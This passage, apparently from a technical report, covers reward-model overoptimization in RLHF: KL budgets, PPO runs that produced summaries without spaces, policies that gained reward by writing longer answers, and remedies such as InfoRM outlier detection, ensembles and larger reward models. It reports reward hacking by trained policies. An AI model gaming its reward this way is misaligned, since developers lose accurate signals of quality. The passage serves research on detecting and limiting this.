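**Choosing the KL budget.** Aouad and colleagues advise letting the KL budget K grow in line with log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others. With a smaller budget, the policy misses some possible improvement, and with a larger one it risks overoptimization. The advice is hard to apply because nobody has measured p for a real dataset. With 300,000 comparisons, p = 1 gives a budget of 12.6, equivalent to best-of-n sampling with roughly 800,000 samples, while p = 0.01 gives 8.0, equivalent to roughly 8,000.

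The warning against a larger budget is based on how real proxies behave, not on the theorem. The proof uses an ideal proxy that returns the expected true reward given the data. Optimizing that proxy harder never lowers quality, though the gain levels off. Quality declines with real proxies because they are overconfident about responses unlike those in their training data. To imitate reinforcement learning, the researchers reweighted the 8,192 sampled responses by the exponential of their scores instead of training a policy, so no response could be more unusual than what the chatbot had already written.

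### Runs that went wrong

Training can move a policy much further from the reference. Huang and colleagues trained summarizers of three sizes with PPO, several times each. Two runs of the smallest, a one-billion-parameter model, ended at KL divergences of about 50 and 85. At their β of 0.05, the penalty took about 2.5 and 4.25 points off the reward, but the scores rose by more than that, so both runs succeeded by the measure used in training. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, chose their summaries over human-written ones less than 20% of the time. One of the summaries ran its words together without spaces, starting with "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedme".

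The one-billion-parameter reward model was already poor before this training began, agreeing with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% and 77% for the larger reward models. Some of the low win rate may reflect that disagreement, but almost anyone would consider a summary without spaces bad. With the same β and learning rate, the best policy with 6.9 billion parameters won nearly 80% of its comparisons.

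Labelers had probably seen few summaries without spaces, so the reward model's score for one was very unreliable. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which strong optimization moves a policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data and whose scores depend mostly on superficial signs of quality.

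Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA found that reinforcement learning often became unstable, and sometimes collapsed, when the prompts were unlike those in the reward model's training data. They therefore took their prompts from that preference dataset.

Their early runs with a 7-billion-parameter reward model also broke down. The policy raised its score largely by writing longer answers. To keep training stable for longer, the team averaged the loss within each answer before averaging over answers, which limited the growth in length. They also normalized the scores within each group and then applied the tanh function, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1. The table shows results from the best checkpoint before collapse. Style control is a version of the Arena-Hard benchmark that adjusts for features such as length and formatting.

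| Setup (all with a KL penalty) | Training step | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averaged over all tokens | 350 | 46.63 | 43.05 |
| Loss averaged within answers first | 550 | 48.71 | 46.60 |
| The same, with bounded rewards | 950 | 50.78 | 45.76 |

Bounding the rewards allowed 400 more training steps and raised the ordinary result by two points, but the result with style control fell slightly. The extra steps seem to have improved the style of the answers more than their substance.

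In Amazon's failed trial of HelpSteer3 prompts for Rufus-Air, the reward rose only slowly while the policy got worse at other tasks. Chang and colleagues attribute this to prompts that the reward model couldn't score reliably. This doesn't look like overoptimization in the usual sense, and it suggests that a policy can lose skills by following a noisy reward signal even if it never learns to score highly.

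### Remedies and their limits

The KL penalty is the standard safeguard, but the evidence for it is mixed. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, so it worked no better than ending the run early. They caution that other training settings might give a different result. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA recommend the penalty when a run collapses early, but they left it out of their final recipe. Every row of their comparison table includes it, so the table doesn't show how much it contributed.

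If the penalty mostly acts like early stopping, developers can stop training early instead, but it is hard to know when. The training score rises throughout, so it can't show when to stop. Scores from the same reward model on new prompts don't help much more. They show whether the gains carry over to other prompts, but the reward model's errors carry over too. Developers need a measure that doesn't share those errors, such as fresh human judgments or at least a judge trained on different data.

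*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes a warning sign that needs no judge during training. Its reward model, InfoRM, passes its hidden state through an information bottleneck, a compressed representation trained to keep what predicts people's choices and discard the rest. In this representation, completions that exploited the reward model were far from the supervised model's completions. The paper measures this with the Mahalanobis distance, which counts distance in standard deviations and allows for correlations between dimensions. If the supervised model's completions follow a normal distribution in this space, the squared distance follows a known distribution, and a program can flag any completion so distant that it would occur less than, say, 1% of the time. A rising share of flagged completions is a signal to stop training.

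A penalty based on the same distance can replace the KL penalty. Miao and colleagues argue that a KL penalty restricts every token, including harmless changes of wording, whereas theirs restricts only what is relevant to the reward model's score. They found the outlier pattern with four language models on 15 datasets, and GPT-4 preferred policies trained with InfoRM to those trained with a standard reward model. But they also used GPT-4 to decide which completions exploited the reward model, so they would have missed any exploitation that GPT-4 didn't detect. A completion can also be an outlier because it is better than anything the supervised model writes, and the penalty would still discourage it.

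Developers can reduce the errors themselves with an ensemble, training several reward models and either averaging their scores or taking a pessimistic value such as the lowest. In the example with normal errors, averaging five models with independent errors cuts the error variance to a fifth, and the quality of the best of 1,000 completions rises from 2.29 to 2.96. If all five models share an error because they learned it from the same labelers or the same base model, averaging does not remove it. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues in which ensembles reduced overoptimization, though they "mitigate but do not eliminate" it, in the words of Eisenstein's title. They also cite a proof by Zhu and colleagues that, if the data cover the relevant completions well enough, a policy trained on a pessimistic reward estimate can succeed where one trained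 on the plain best-fitting reward fails. A drawback of using the lowest of five scores is that it also marks down a good answer that just one model scores too low.

Fresh preference data may be the most direct remedy. In the example with rare huge errors, 10,000 random comparisons from the reference policy would include only about 20 flawed completions. Once a policy has learned to write them, a few dozen new comparisons of its output would expose the reward model's error. Ziegler and colleagues collected data this way in 2019, retraining the reward model as the policy changed. The method is slow and expensive because people have to label during the run, and the policy can learn to exploit a new error after each correction. The slow growth with log M doesn't necessarily apply here, since the theory assumes that someone picks the pairs before learning anything about the rewards. Aouad and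 colleagues leave the adaptive case to future work.

A larger reward model is the remedy with the clearest support. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA compared reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the largest gave the best Arena-Hard result with style control and much steadier answer lengths. The policy trained with it also solved about 3% more problems on a mathematics competition than the policy trained with the smallest. With the 72-billion-parameter model, an 8-billion-parameter policy did about as well without the stabilizing techniques as with them (89.37 against 89.11 with style control). These results agree with the trend that Gao and colleagues found at much smaller sizes. But the reward model was nine times the size of the policy, and developers of the largest policies can't match that ratio. A larger reward model also can't correct a mistake that most labelers make.

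Developers also disagree about when in training to use a reward model. Amazon puts this stage last to limit exploitation, though Chang and colleagues admit that the order doesn't protect earlier gains, because every stage changes the same weights. NVIDIA puts it first because it made answers less wordy and repetitive, which helped the later stages on mathematics and code. Those later stages use automatic checkers, so they can partly repair any damage from the reward model stage, at least on tasks a program can check, whereas Amazon's order has no later stage to do so. Neither team reports trying the other's order with its own models.
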